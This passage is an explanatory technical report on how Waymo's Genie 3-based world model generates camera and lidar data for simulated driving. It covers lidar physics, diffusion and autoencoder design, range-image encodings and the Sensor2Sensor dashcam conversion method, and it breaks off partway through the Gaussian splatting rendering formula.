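# How the Waymo World Model turns Genie 3's video knowledge into camera and lidar data

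## What Waymo announced, and the background needed to follow it

The Waymo World Model is a driving simulator that generates the camera images and laser-scanner (lidar) distance measurements a self-driving car would record on a drive that never happened. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, announced it in a blog post on 6 February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, that generates scenes a user can move through. The simulator is for testing the Waymo Driver, the software and sensors that drive Waymo's cars, in situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for on real roads.

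Most of the post consists of short clips. In one, a car crosses the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow, with its own shadow visible in the front camera. In others, it encounters a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lion, a pedestrian in a T. rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Waymo also published two interactive viewers for the generated lidar data, one showing an ordinary city street and the other an encounter with an elephant. Waymo's cars have scanned many streets with lidar but presumably very few elephants, so it is not obvious where the model could have learned what an elephant looks like in a lidar scan.

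According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn from scratch on road recordings alone, which limits them to what the recording cars encountered. Waymo instead started with Genie 3, which had already trained on an "extremely large and diverse set of videos". Waymo then trained it further, and describes the effect as "transferring that vast world knowledge from 2D video into 3D lidar outputs", in the form that Waymo's own hardware would record.

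This is the central technical claim of the announcement, and it requires two abilities, either of which a model could have without the other. The model has to give the elephant a plausible three-dimensional shape, although its training data probably showed elephants only in two-dimensional video. It also has to sample that shape as a particular make of laser scanner would, with the right point density and gaps.

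### What a camera and a lidar measure

Each pixel in a camera image records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from one direction, but not how far that light has travelled. A nearby toy car and a distant real car can fill the same pixels, so image-based software has to infer distance from cues such as the usual size of a car or how much an object's position shifts between two cameras' views.

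A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If a pulse comes back after a time t, the surface that reflected it is at a distance of c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from 150 metres away takes about one microsecond. Measuring a distance to within a centimetre requires timing the echo to within about 67 trillionths of a second. Each measurement, called a return, records the distance and the strength and shape of the echo. The returns from a scan form a point cloud when plotted in space.

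Point clouds have gaps that photographs do not. Two beams separated by a fifth of a degree land 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a distant pedestrian may show up as only a handful of points. Some pulses never come back, because they go into open sky or bounce off a mirror-like surface in another direction. Lidar also doesn't measure colour, so it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

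Cameras and lidar therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) assigns three-dimensional shape to lidar, street signs and traffic-light colours to cameras, and speed to radar, which also works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo has an interest in arguing for multiple types of sensor, since rival developers have long maintained that cameras are enough. Whichever side is right, the simulator has to supply both camera and lidar data because the Waymo Driver uses both.

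If engineers fed the Driver generated video and left the lidar input empty, they would be testing a car with broken lidar. Adding realistic lidar data wouldn't help much unless it matched the video. If the camera images show a cyclist 8 metres away and the point cloud puts the cyclist at 11, the Driver gets a contradiction that wouldn't occur on a real street, and engineers learn more from its reaction about the simulator's mistakes than about its driving. Engineers could avoid sensor data altogether by giving the planning software a list of objects and their positions. That test is useful and takes little computing power, but it doesn't check whether the car can detect the cyclist.

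Recordings from real drives contain matching data from every sensor, but only for the path the car actually took. Waymo compares replaying them, which is called open-loop simulation, to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop simulation, the Driver's actions change what its sensors receive next. If the Driver brakes three seconds in, where the recorded car kept going, every later image and lidar scan has to be different, and no recording of those exists. When Waymo explained the need for closed-loop simulation in August 2026, it linked the phrase to the world model announcement.

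### The sensors on Waymo's cars

"Waymo's hardware suite" varies by generation. The sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and external microphones, with overlapping views of up to 500 metres around the vehicle (Waymo, 2024). The fifth generation, on the company's Jaguar I-PACE cars, has 29 cameras and 5 lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*.

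In the post announcing driverless operation of the new system, Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel image sensor as the system's core. It says this resolution lets the car cover its surroundings with fewer cameras than 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would need. According to the same post, short-range lidars let the Driver attach accurate distances to what the cameras show, which matters most close to the car, beside pedestrians and opening car doors, where an error of centimetres counts.

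Both generations are on the road. The sixth is fitted to an electric van, the Ojai, which became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The vans run alongside the existing Jaguars (Garcia, 2026, *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*). The two vehicles have different lidar scanners, mounted in different places, so a scan that is right for one is wrong for the other. The world model announcement does not specify which generation's lidar the model imitates or whether it can switch between them.

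The announcement also doesn't mention radar. It names camera and lidar data as the model's outputs, but a sixth-generation car also has 6 radars, out of 23 cameras, lidars and radars in total. A test of the complete Driver would need radar data, and Waymo has not explained where that data would come from.

### How a generative world model works

In this report, a world model is a generative model that predicts how a scene will look next, given what came before and what the viewer or vehicle does. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with making the term popular. It also points out that the main difference from a video game is that no game engine runs in the background. Programmers write the rules for how a ball rolls or a mirror reflects in a game, while a world model has to learn to reproduce these effects from examples alone.

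Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions fit a very large body of data, which for Genie 3 is a vast collection of videos. In post-training, they use narrower data to adapt the model to a particular task. This second stage can be comparatively small because the model has already learned how objects look and move. However, training hard on the narrow data can erase some of what the model learned from the broad data. Waymo needs its simulator to learn lidar without losing that earlier knowledge, such as what an elephant looks like.

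**Diffusion** is the most common way to generate the images themselves. In training, the developer takes a real image x and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here α runs from 1, which leaves the image clean, down to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and predicts the noise. Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it, and repeats, often for tens of steps, until an image remains. A text description, an earlier frame or a steering command can be an extra input at every step to guide the result. The data x can be any grid of numbers, including a lidar scan arranged in that form.

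Working on full-size images this way takes a lot of computation, so most systems compress them first. An **autoencoder** is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses the data into a small set of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the data from it. An encoder that shrinks each side of a 1280 × 720 image by a factor of eight leaves a grid of 160 × 90, or 14,400 positions instead of 921,600, with several numbers at each. The diffusion model then generates latents, and the decoder turns them into pictures. The usual type of autoencoder is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its training includes a penalty that keeps the latents close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that the decoder can handle new latents as well as those from training. But if the decoder cannot rebuild a thin pole from a latent, the simulation will contain no thin poles, however good the diffusion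 model is.

**Attention** keeps the parts of a scene consistent with each other. For every position in its input, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares each position's query with the keys of all the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In standard notation, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. A patch of bumper at the edge of one camera's image can use information from the patch of the same bumper in the next camera's image, or from the lidar points that fall on it. Because every position is compared with every other, doubling the number of positions quadruples the number of pairs. The 14,400 positions of a single compressed frame make about 207 million pairs.

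The last piece is the order in which things come out. Some video models generate a whole clip at once. That does not suit a closed loop, because the model would have to finish the clip before the car had decided what to do in it. **Autoregressive generation** produces the sequence piece by piece, each piece based on those before it. If x_t stands for the frame at step t (or, for a car, the full set of sensor readings) and a_t for the action taken at that step, the probability of a whole drive is a product of single steps:

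p(x₁, …, x_T | a₁, …, a_T) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, a₁, …, a_t)

Each factor depends only on the past and the current action, so the driving system can choose its next action after receiving the latest frame. Many autoregressive models use diffusion for each step.

Its characteristic weakness is **drift**. During training the model typically continues from real frames, but in use it continues from its own, so each frame carries over the small errors in earlier frames and adds more. At 24 frames per second, one minute of simulation is a chain of 1,440 frames. Moderate drift may go unnoticed on video, but it matters more in lidar data. If a wall moves 2 centimetres closer with every scan, it will be 2 metres out of place after a hundred scans, and a car that measures distances will respond to the error.

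### Genie 3, the model underneath

Google DeepMind presented Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that takes a text prompt and generates a world that a user can move through in real time, at 720p and 24 frames per second. The worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model's visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. In one example, the trees beside a building are still the same after going out of view and coming back. Users can also type in events while the simulation runs, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. The product page, *Create your own worlds*, gives the frame rate as 20 to 24 frames per second and lists training autonomous vehicles as a possible use.

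Genie 3 is autoregressive, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter say is generally harder than producing an entire video at once, because inaccuracies tend to accumulate and the history the model must take into account grows with every frame. They do not say whether Genie 3 uses diffusion, how it compresses its frames or how many parameters it has.

For lidar, the most important property of Genie 3 is that it keeps no explicit 3D model of the scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast it with methods such as Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from many small soft blobs in 3D space and can then render it from new viewpoints. They see the lack of a 3D model as a strength because worlds made frame by frame can be far more dynamic. They describe Genie 3's consistency as emergent, meaning that it came out of training without a separate mechanism.

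An engineer using a game engine or a splat reconstruction can compute lidar data by sending a virtual ray into the scene and noting where it hits something. This doesn't work with Genie 3, which has no surfaces for the ray to hit. Whatever it has learned about the shape of an elephant, for example, is spread across its parameters and comes out only as pixels. Waymo therefore had to either get the model to generate lidar data as a second output or recover the geometry from the generated images afterwards. Waymo describes transferring knowledge "into 3D lidar outputs", which suggests the first approach but isn't conclusive.

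The limits that Parker-Holder and Fruchter list also look more serious from behind a steering wheel than they do in a demonstration of fantasy landscapes:

- Modelling complex interactions between several independent agents remains an open research problem. Traffic consists of little else.
- Genie 3 cannot reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy. The Waymo Driver carries detailed maps and treats them as another input, as Waymo explains, so a generated street that departs from the map would confuse matters.
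- Legible text often appears only if the prompt contains it, which is a problem for road signs.
- The range of actions that an agent can carry out directly is narrow.
- A session lasts minutes, not hours.

Resolution is another limitation, although Google DeepMind does not list it. A 720p frame has a little over 0.9 megapixels, while one image from Waymo's new 17-megapixel sensor has about 18 times as many. A Waymo car also needs views in all directions at once. Waymo writes that it adapted Genie 3 "for the rigors of the driving domain". Its engineers can set the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, which should ease the first problem on Google DeepMind's list. Waymo has not published how far the adaptation removes the other problems.

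*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 on 27 October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and steering by Google's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, continuous interaction lasts around a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, and drift is still a limitation. The page describes early experiments in robotics but does not list driving among the future applications. Waymo's announcement, published nearly nine months earlier, links the simulator only to Genie 3.

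### What Waymo disclosed and what it did not

The February post is a product announcement with little technical detail. It establishes that the model is a version of Genie 3, post-trained to produce camera and lidar data. Waymo has disclosed almost none of what an engineer would need to rebuild it.

| Subject | What Waymo disclosed | What Waymo did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Genie 3 as the base, with specialised post-training | The type of network, how it produces two kinds of data, and which parts of Genie 3 Waymo changed |
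| Size | Nothing | Number of parameters, computing power for training |
| Training data | Large and diverse videos for Genie 3's pre-training | The amount and kind of data in the post-training, including whether it paired camera images with lidar scans |
| Lidar encoding | "4D point clouds" in the interactive viewers | The form in which the model generates a scan, and whether it includes the strength and shape of the echo |
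| Sensors generated | Cameras and lidar | How many of each, at what resolution and frame rate, for which hardware generation, and anything about radar |
| Control | Driving actions, scene layout and text prompts | How these inputs enter the model |
| Longer simulations | A more efficient variant with a "dramatic reduction in compute" | The method, the size of the reduction and the length of the runs |
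| Quality | Selected clips and two interactive viewers | Test scores of any kind |

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations at the time of the announcement.

Of these missing details, the training data and the format of the lidar output would explain more about the model than its parameter count would. The natural guess is that Waymo post-trained the model on its fleet's own recordings, of which it has millions of miles, but the announcement does not confirm this. Every camera image in those recordings comes with a lidar scan of the same moment, which would have given the model a direct way to learn how an object's appearance relates to its lidar returns, at least for objects found on roads. The format of the lidar output matters because it determines how much of a video model's existing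 skill can carry over.

In its acknowledgements, Waymo names 18 key contributors and separately thanks 22 people from Google DeepMind, including Parker-Holder and Fruchter, for discussions and insights. That wording suggests that Waymo's own staff did most of the adaptation.

A later paper, *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), describes in full a related but separate model that converts dashcam video into the eight camera views and top-mounted lidar scan of a self-driving car. Of the paper's 15 authors, 11 appear in the world model's acknowledgements, 7 of them as key contributors. *Sensor2Sensor*'s model has about 250 million parameters, almost certainly a small fraction of what a system built on Genie 3 needs, although Waymo has not given a figure.

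## Writing a lidar scan as an image

Genie 3 produces grids of pixels, while a point cloud is a list of coordinates whose order has no meaning. This makes point clouds awkward for networks built for images, many of which rely on convolution, which computes each output from a pixel and its neighbours. In a point cloud, the entries on either side of a point on a kerb might be a rooftop and a tree. The lack of order also makes training difficult. The diffusion loss compares predicted and actual noise position by position, so with 100,000 unordered points the developer would first have to decide which real point to compare with each generated one. The number of points also varies between scans.

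In *Into the LidarVerse*, Che, Ren and colleagues (2026) present a world model from the chip maker NVIDIA that generates only lidar. They say that working directly on unordered points is inefficient and prevents developers from simply reusing existing image and video generators. The second problem matters more for Waymo, because its approach depends on reusing a video generator.

Dividing space into small boxes and marking the ones that contain a point would also impose an order, but it takes a great many boxes. *CrossLiDAR* (Nguyen, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compares its lidar generator with OpenDWM, an open driving model that works this way. OpenDWM divides a space 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 8 metres high into 26 million boxes, each about 16 centimetres wide and 12.5 centimetres high. Nearly all of them are empty. By comparison, the roof lidar in Waymo's public dataset sends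 out about 170,000 pulses per sweep.

A range image avoids the waste by keeping the order in which the scanner takes its measurements. A spinning lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a fixed angle, and fires them repeatedly as it turns. Each row of the image corresponds to one laser, each column to one firing direction, and each pixel holds the measured distance. Neighbouring pixels therefore hold measurements from neighbouring directions, and every scan has the same size.

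### From pixel to point and back

A pixel's row gives the elevation angle φ, its column gives the horizontal angle θ, and its value is the distance r. These three numbers fix a point in space:

x = r · cos φ · cos θ

y = r · cos φ · sin θ

z = r · sin φ

In Waymo's convention, the vehicle's x axis points forward, y left and z up. A pixel might have a distance of 20 metres, a horizontal angle of 30° and an elevation of −5°. The cosine of −5° is 0.996, so x is 20 × 0.996 × 0.866, or 17.3 metres, and y is 20 × 0.996 × 0.5, or 10.0 metres. The sine of −5° is −0.087, so z is 20 × −0.087, or −1.7 metres. If the scanner sits 2 metres above the road, the pulse has hit something about 30 centimetres off the ground, perhaps a bumper.

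The reverse calculation starts with r = √(x² + y² + z²), θ = atan2(y, x) and φ = arcsin(z/r), where atan2 is the version of the arctangent that covers the full circle. Che and colleagues then assign each point to the laser beam closest to it in angle. If several points fall on the same beam, they keep the one nearest the sensor, as does *R3DPA* (2026), another lidar generator. This makes physical sense because a near surface blocks the view of a far one. A range image therefore contains nothing about what lies behind the first surface, which is why Che and colleagues call it a 2.5-dimensional format.

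Waymo has released its lidar data as range images since it published its Open Dataset, described in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019). The roof lidar's image has 64 rows and 2,650 columns, according to *WOMD-LiDAR* (2023), which covers a later Waymo dataset. Each column therefore spans 0.136°. The centre of the image faces forward, and the example pixel lies about 221 columns from it. The pixel's row is harder to work out because the beams are unevenly spaced, according to Waymo's *Perception* page. They cover elevations from −17.6° to +2.4°, and Waymo supplies a table of their exact angles.

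Waymo hasn't confirmed that the world model generates range images, but they are the most likely choice. Waymo already stores its lidar recordings as range images, and its researchers used them in the only lidar generator they have described in full.

### Waymo's published encoding

That generator is *Sensor2Sensor*, in which Wang and colleagues say they chose range images to make use of generators built for two-dimensional pictures. Each pixel has four channels, where a colour photograph has three:

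- **Range** is the distance in metres. Wang and colleagues clamp it at 150 metres and divide by 150, so that it runs from 0 to 1.
- **Intensity** is the strength of the echo, also scaled to between 0 and 1.
- **Elongation** measures how far the echo has been stretched in time, on the same scale.
- **Validity** is 1 if a pulse came back and 0 if it didn't.

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a weak echo that was also strongly elongated was a good sign of dust, fog or rain, while weakness alone was not enough to tell. If a simulator generated snowstorms without elongation, the Waymo Driver would lack a clue it can use to avoid braking for a cloud of spray. Most other developers leave the elongation channel out. Che and colleagues, for example, generate range and validity, with intensity optional.

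The encoding's four channels have room for only one echo per pulse, so it drops some of what Waymo's scanners record. A pulse that clips the edge of a leaf and then hits a wall produces two echoes, and the Open Dataset has a separate range image for each.

The range channel is scaled so that small errors in its values become large errors in distance. An error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be invisible in a photograph, but in the range channel it is 1.5 metres, enough to move a parked car into the next lane. Even one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, 1/255 of the scale, would be 59 centimetres. To place a surface within 2 centimetres, the network has to keep its error below about 0.00013. Video models have never needed that precision, because viewers don't notice if a wall is 0.4 per cent too bright.

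### What each part of the autoencoder's training prevents

Wang and colleagues compress the range image with an autoencoder of its own, separate from the one for camera images. Both its encoder and its decoder are convolutional. Each position in the compressed grid holds 16 numbers, twice as many as in their image autoencoder, and a diffusion model then generates these latents alongside the camera latents. In training, the autoencoder minimises a weighted sum:

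loss = L1 (range, intensity, elongation) + cross-entropy (validity) + LPIPS (surface normals, intensity, elongation, validity) + KL

Wang and colleagues define these terms without arguing for each one, but their purposes follow from the mathematics.

**The L1 terms** add up the absolute differences between the original and rebuilt values, and keep the distances, echo strengths and echo lengths accurate. Squared differences, the obvious alternative, handle edges badly. Suppose the latent leaves it unclear whether a pixel at the edge of a car belongs to the car, 10 metres away, or to a wall at 30 metres, with odds of 60 to 40. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 18 metres, which is in empty air, while the guess with the smallest expected absolute error is the median, 10 metres, which is on the car. *GEM* (2026), another lidar world model, reports that in practice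 squared error makes neighbouring pixels too smooth and degrades object edges.

**The cross-entropy term** deals with missing returns. If v is the true validity (0 or 1) and v̂ the predicted probability of a return, it equals

−[v · log v̂ + (1 − v) · log(1 − v̂)]

For a pulse that did come back, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. This heavy penalty for confident mistakes discourages the decoder from filling the sky with points or leaving holes in a lorry. Keeping validity in its own channel also helps avoid false points. If a distance of zero stood for "no return", a slight blur between an empty pixel and a surface at 40 metres would create a point at 20 metres.

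**LPIPS**, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares two images by passing both through a network that has already learned to recognise things in photographs. It then measures how far the network's internal activations differ:

LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σᵢ 1/(HᵢWᵢ) · Σₕ,w ‖wᵢ ⊙ (yⁱₕw − ŷⁱₕw)‖²

Here i indexes the network's layers, Hᵢ and Wᵢ are the height and width of a layer's output, and yⁱₕw and ŷⁱₕw are the activations for the two images at one position. Earlier work fitted the weights wᵢ to people's judgements of similarity. A faint, blurred lane marking adds little to an L1 loss because it takes up few pixels, but LPIPS penalises it more heavily because the pattern has changed.

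Wang and colleagues apply LPIPS to surface normals, the directions that the surfaces face, rather than to the range channel itself. They compute the normals after converting the distances to 3D points. Small errors in distance can change the normals a lot. At 20 metres, neighbouring pixels in a row of the Open Dataset's roof lidar are about 5 centimetres apart. If a wall faces the scanner and one of its pixels is 2 centimetres too far away, the range error is only 0.00013 on the 0-to-1 scale, but the wall appears to tilt by about 23° at that spot. The LPIPS term therefore discourages rippled walls and roads that would score well on distance alone.

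**The KL term**, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the usual bell-curve penalty of a VAE. The encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent number, and the term is

½ · Σ(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. It stops the encoder from scattering the latents of real scans into distant clusters with untrained gaps between them. It can also reduce accuracy, because a latent that has to look like random noise can carry less detail. Che and colleagues use the same penalty with a weight of one millionth. Wang and colleagues don't give their weights.

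### Depth edges and tools made for colour video

In a photograph, a pixel at the edge of a car can blend the car's colour with that of the wall behind it without harm, but blending their distances in a range image creates a point in the air between them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this depth bleeding in *L3DR*. They also found wavy surfaces and rounded edges in scans from range-image diffusion models, and built a separate step that repairs the scans after generation.

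Che and colleagues trace the problem to convolution, which most autoencoders for colour video use. A convolution combines each pixel with its neighbours using a fixed set of weights, whether or not they belong to the same object. In a range image, neighbouring pixels may be metres apart in depth.

Their own autoencoder uses neighbourhood attention instead. Each position still draws only on a window around it, 5 positions high and 35 wide, but the weights depend on what the window contains. For a position on a bumper, the rest of the bumper can get most of the weight and the wall behind it very little. The window is wide and low to suit the scans Che and colleagues use, which are 64 pixels high and 1,024 wide. It also wraps around from one side of the image to the other, because the left and right edges both face backwards. *R3DPA* describes a convolutional autoencoder with horizontal filters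 and the same wrapping.

Autoencoders for colour video typically merge several frames into one latent, which works because little changes between frames. Lidar scans usually arrive only ten or twenty times a second, so more changes between them, and Che and colleagues keep a separate latent for each scan. They shrink each side of the image by a factor of eight and store 64 numbers per position. This reduces 65,536 pixels to 1,024 positions, which makes the later attention steps practical, although the amount of data only halves.

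They compared their autoencoder with two made for colour video, NVIDIA's Cosmos CV and Wan2.1, and two earlier ones for lidar, LiDM and Cosmos LiDARGen. They trained each autoencoder on range images from the Waymo Open Dataset, then trained the same kind of diffusion model on its latents. The last two columns give scores for the generated scans, where lower is better. One score compares the features that a point-cloud network extracts from real and generated scans, and the other compares where the points fall when seen from above.

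| Autoencoder | Compression (height × width × time) | Mean range error when rebuilding a scan | Feature distance | Layout distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos CV | 8 × 8 × 4 | 0.79 m | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 8 × 8 × 4 | 0.40 m | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| Che and colleagues | 16 × 16 × 1 | 0.14 m | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| LiDM | 4 × 8 × 1 | 0.37 m | 36.2 | 5.5 |
| Cosmos LiDARGen | 8 × 8 × 1 | 0.61 m | 85.4 | 8.0 |
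| Che and colleagues | 8 × 8 × 1 | 0.07 m | 18.2 | 9.1 |

The advantage in rebuilding scans is large. Che and colleagues also conclude that their latents are much easier for a diffusion model to learn, but the evidence for this is mixed. The feature distance results support it, but their most accurate autoencoder ranks last on layout distance.

The colour-video autoencoders also compress time, so the comparison with them changes both the architecture and the compression. A further experiment held compression at 8 × 8 × 1 and replaced convolution with attention. This cut the relative range error from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent and the computation by 57 per cent, but hardly changed consistency from one sweep to the next.

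These results are limited evidence about Waymo's situation, because Che and colleagues trained every autoencoder from scratch and so tested the design of the video tools, not what those tools had learned from video. *HelloWorld* (2026), a paper on generative driving models, instead starts its lidar autoencoder from the trained weights of a colour-video autoencoder and continues training on lidar. This autoencoder has a validity channel, and extra loss terms that discourage points floating between surfaces and preserve fine detail at several scales. Waymo's published autoencoder is also convolutional, and relies on its loss terms to keep surfaces clean. Nobody has compared it directly with the attention-based design. When Che and colleagues rebuilt *Sensor2Sensor* for comparison, they gave it their own autoencoder.

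### Scaling and resizing

If distances are divided by a maximum of 150 metres, an error of 0.01 in the scaled value amounts to 1.5 metres at any distance. A logarithmic scale that uses log(r + 1), where r is the distance in metres, and has the same maximum is more precise than the linear scale up to about 29 metres and less precise beyond that. On the logarithmic scale, an error of 0.01 amounts to 30 centimetres at 5 metres and about 5 metres at 100.

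Nguyen and colleagues examined how logarithmic scaling changes the distribution of distances in Waymo's lidar data. Most of the roof lidar's returns come from nearby surfaces, with a long tail of distant ones, and the logarithm made that distribution much less lopsided. It made little difference for the four lidars around the sides of the car, whose data stop at 20 metres. When they compared autoencoders using logarithmic and linear scaling, both rebuilt the side scans almost equally well, and they chose linear scaling for those lidars. They didn't run this comparison on the roof lidar, so their argument for using the logarithm there is based on the shape of the distribution. Wang and colleagues scale the roof lidar's distances linearly.

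Resizing the images did more harm. Image generators often need dimensions that divide evenly several times, so developers stretch their input slightly to fit. When Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the side lidars' images from 200 × 600 to 224 × 608 pixels, the rebuilt cars and trees came out noisy and visibly distorted. With the same autoencoder, the Chamfer distance, which is the average squared distance from each point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other, doubled. As in depth bleeding, the errors arise because a new row between a car at 10 metres and a wall at 30 gets a value in between. Nguyen and colleagues avoided resizing by using a transformer, a network built from attention layers, which accepts images of almost any size.

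They also alter the data before training by filling the gaps in each side scan with estimated distances. This makes the images smoother but removes the pattern of missing returns. Che and colleagues keep that pattern but use 1,024 columns where Waymo's dataset has 2,650, so their points are 2.6 times as far apart horizontally. Neither shortcut would suit a simulator that has to imitate a particular scanner.

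### What ties a scan to one car's hardware

Two different scanners at the same spot would produce different range images of the same street. A scanner's **beam angles** determine which vertical angle each row represents. If software reads a scan with another scanner's table of beam angles and a row is off by 0.3°, a surface 50 metres away shifts up or down by 26 centimetres. Image dimensions also vary. The side lidars' images measure 200 × 600 pixels in one of Waymo's datasets and 116 × 150 in the other, according to Nguyen and colleagues and *WOMD-LiDAR*.

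Range limits differ too. For the 2019 dataset, Waymo cut off the roof lidar's data at 75 metres and the side lidars' at 20. A model trained on that dataset has no examples of anything farther away, and a car on a motorway covers 75 metres in two and a half seconds. The *Sensor2Sensor* limit is twice as long, at 150 metres, but a stronger scanner's return from 200 metres would still appear at 150.

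A scanner's **mounting** determines which surfaces it can detect. With the lowest beam at −17.6°, a scanner 2 metres above the road first hits the ground more than 6 metres away. The side lidars cover this gap by scanning straight down as well as outwards. Each scanner has a calibration matrix that converts its measurements to the vehicle's coordinates, and an error of 1° in that matrix moves a point 50 metres away by 87 centimetres. Engineers can't turn one car's scan into another's by moving the points, because a scanner in a new position would detect surfaces that were hidden from the old one.

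**Missing returns** depend on the scanner's power and sensitivity as well as on the scene. Wet roads, for example, send back fewer pulses. Intensity values also don't carry over from one scanner to another. Nguyen and colleagues report that values in the 2019 dataset reach about 4 million for the roof lidar and only 40.5 for the side lidars.

**Sweep timing** is the least visible of these properties. A spinning lidar records its image one column at a time. *MVSim-SLAM-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated recordings for testing navigation software, gives the firing time of column c as c · T/N, where T is the duration of the sweep and N is the number of columns. Each column is measured from wherever the scanner is at that moment. At 10 sweeps a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during one sweep. In Waymo's format the first and last columns both face backwards, so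 a parked van directly behind that car is 3 metres farther away at the right edge of the image than at the left.

Software can correct this for stationary objects if it has the car's position at each firing, and Waymo stores that position with every pixel. Moving objects are harder to correct for. A lorry that fills a quarter of the view while overtaking at 10 metres per second appears in the scan about 25 centimetres too long or too short, depending on which way the scanner turns. A real scan never shows every surface at the same instant, so a simulator has to reproduce these distortions and match them to the motion that the Driver has just chosen.

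Developers may not need a separate model for each kind of scanner. Che and colleagues trained one autoencoder on lidars with 32, 64 and 128 beams, and it rebuilt each kind of scan more accurately than an autoencoder trained on that kind alone. On Waymo's scans, the mean range error fell from 5.6 to 3.7 centimetres. They then gave the generator an extra input that identifies the scanner, and it produced three different scan patterns from the same street map. Waymo could do something similar for its two generations of vehicle if it had recordings from both.

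Simulating all the lidars on a Waymo car requires several range images that are consistent with each other. Nguyen and colleagues generate the four side lidars together, with attention between the scanners so that a car visible to two of them has the same shape and position in both. Adding this and attention across time cut one measure of the difference from real scans by 89 per cent compared with simply stacking the images, though they didn't test the two additions separately. Their experiments leave out the roof lidar, which is the only one Wang and colleagues generate.

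## Waymo's published method for turning a dashcam video into camera and lidar data

According to Waymo's announcement, the world model can take video from a phone, dashcam or other ordinary camera and simulate how the Waymo Driver would have recorded the same scene. The three examples are from Norway, Arches National Park in Utah and Death Valley in California. Waymo says this approach gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality" because it starts from real footage, but doesn't explain how the conversion works.

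Only part of the result can be factual in that sense. A dashcam films the road ahead and doesn't measure distances, but the Driver needs lidar scans and camera views in every direction. The model therefore has to invent what appears beside and behind the car.

Sensor2Sensor is the closest thing to a technical description of the feature. Wang and colleagues, from Waymo, Google DeepMind and two American universities, presented the paper at CVPR 2026, a major computer-vision conference. The world model may convert dashcam video differently, and the paper cites it only in a list of related generative models.

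A fleet records only where it drives, and most of its hours are uneventful. People rarely save or upload an ordinary drive, so Wang and colleagues expect public dashcam video to contain a disproportionate share of crashes, near misses and odd behaviour. These events also really happened, so they are known to be possible.

### Making training pairs from Waymo's own recordings

Training a converter directly would require dashcam videos paired with Waymo sensor data from the same drives. Hardly any such pairs exist, because cars with dashcams don't normally carry Waymo's sensors. Some methods can learn to translate between unmatched collections, such as photographs and paintings. Wang and colleagues considered these methods too weak for the task because they lack the geometric knowledge to build a consistent set of sensor readings from a single video.

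Waymo already had the harder half of each pair, the real sensor logs, so it worked backwards to create the missing dashcam video. The team took about 100,000 ten-second logs, roughly 278 hours of driving, and reconstructed each one as a three-dimensional scene that changes over time. They then placed a virtual dashcam in each scene and rendered the video it would have recorded.

### How Gaussian splatting rebuilds a scene

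The rebuilding method comes from Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*. It represents a scene as soft ellipsoids, or Gaussians, between one and five million of them in the scenes they tested. Each Gaussian has a centre μ, an opacity, a colour that can change with the viewing direction, and a matrix Σ that describes its shape. Its density at a point x fades with distance from the centre:

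G(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The shape matrix is Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ, where S stretches the ellipsoid along its three axes and R rotates it. A wide, flat ellipsoid can cover a patch of road, and a long, thin one can represent part of a pole. Kerbl and colleagues adjust S and R separately because small changes to Σ can easily produce a matrix that doesn't describe any ellipsoid.

To render a picture, the software projects each ellipsoid onto the image, where it becomes a soft-edged ellipse called a splat. It sorts the splats from near to far and blends them at every pixel:

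C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

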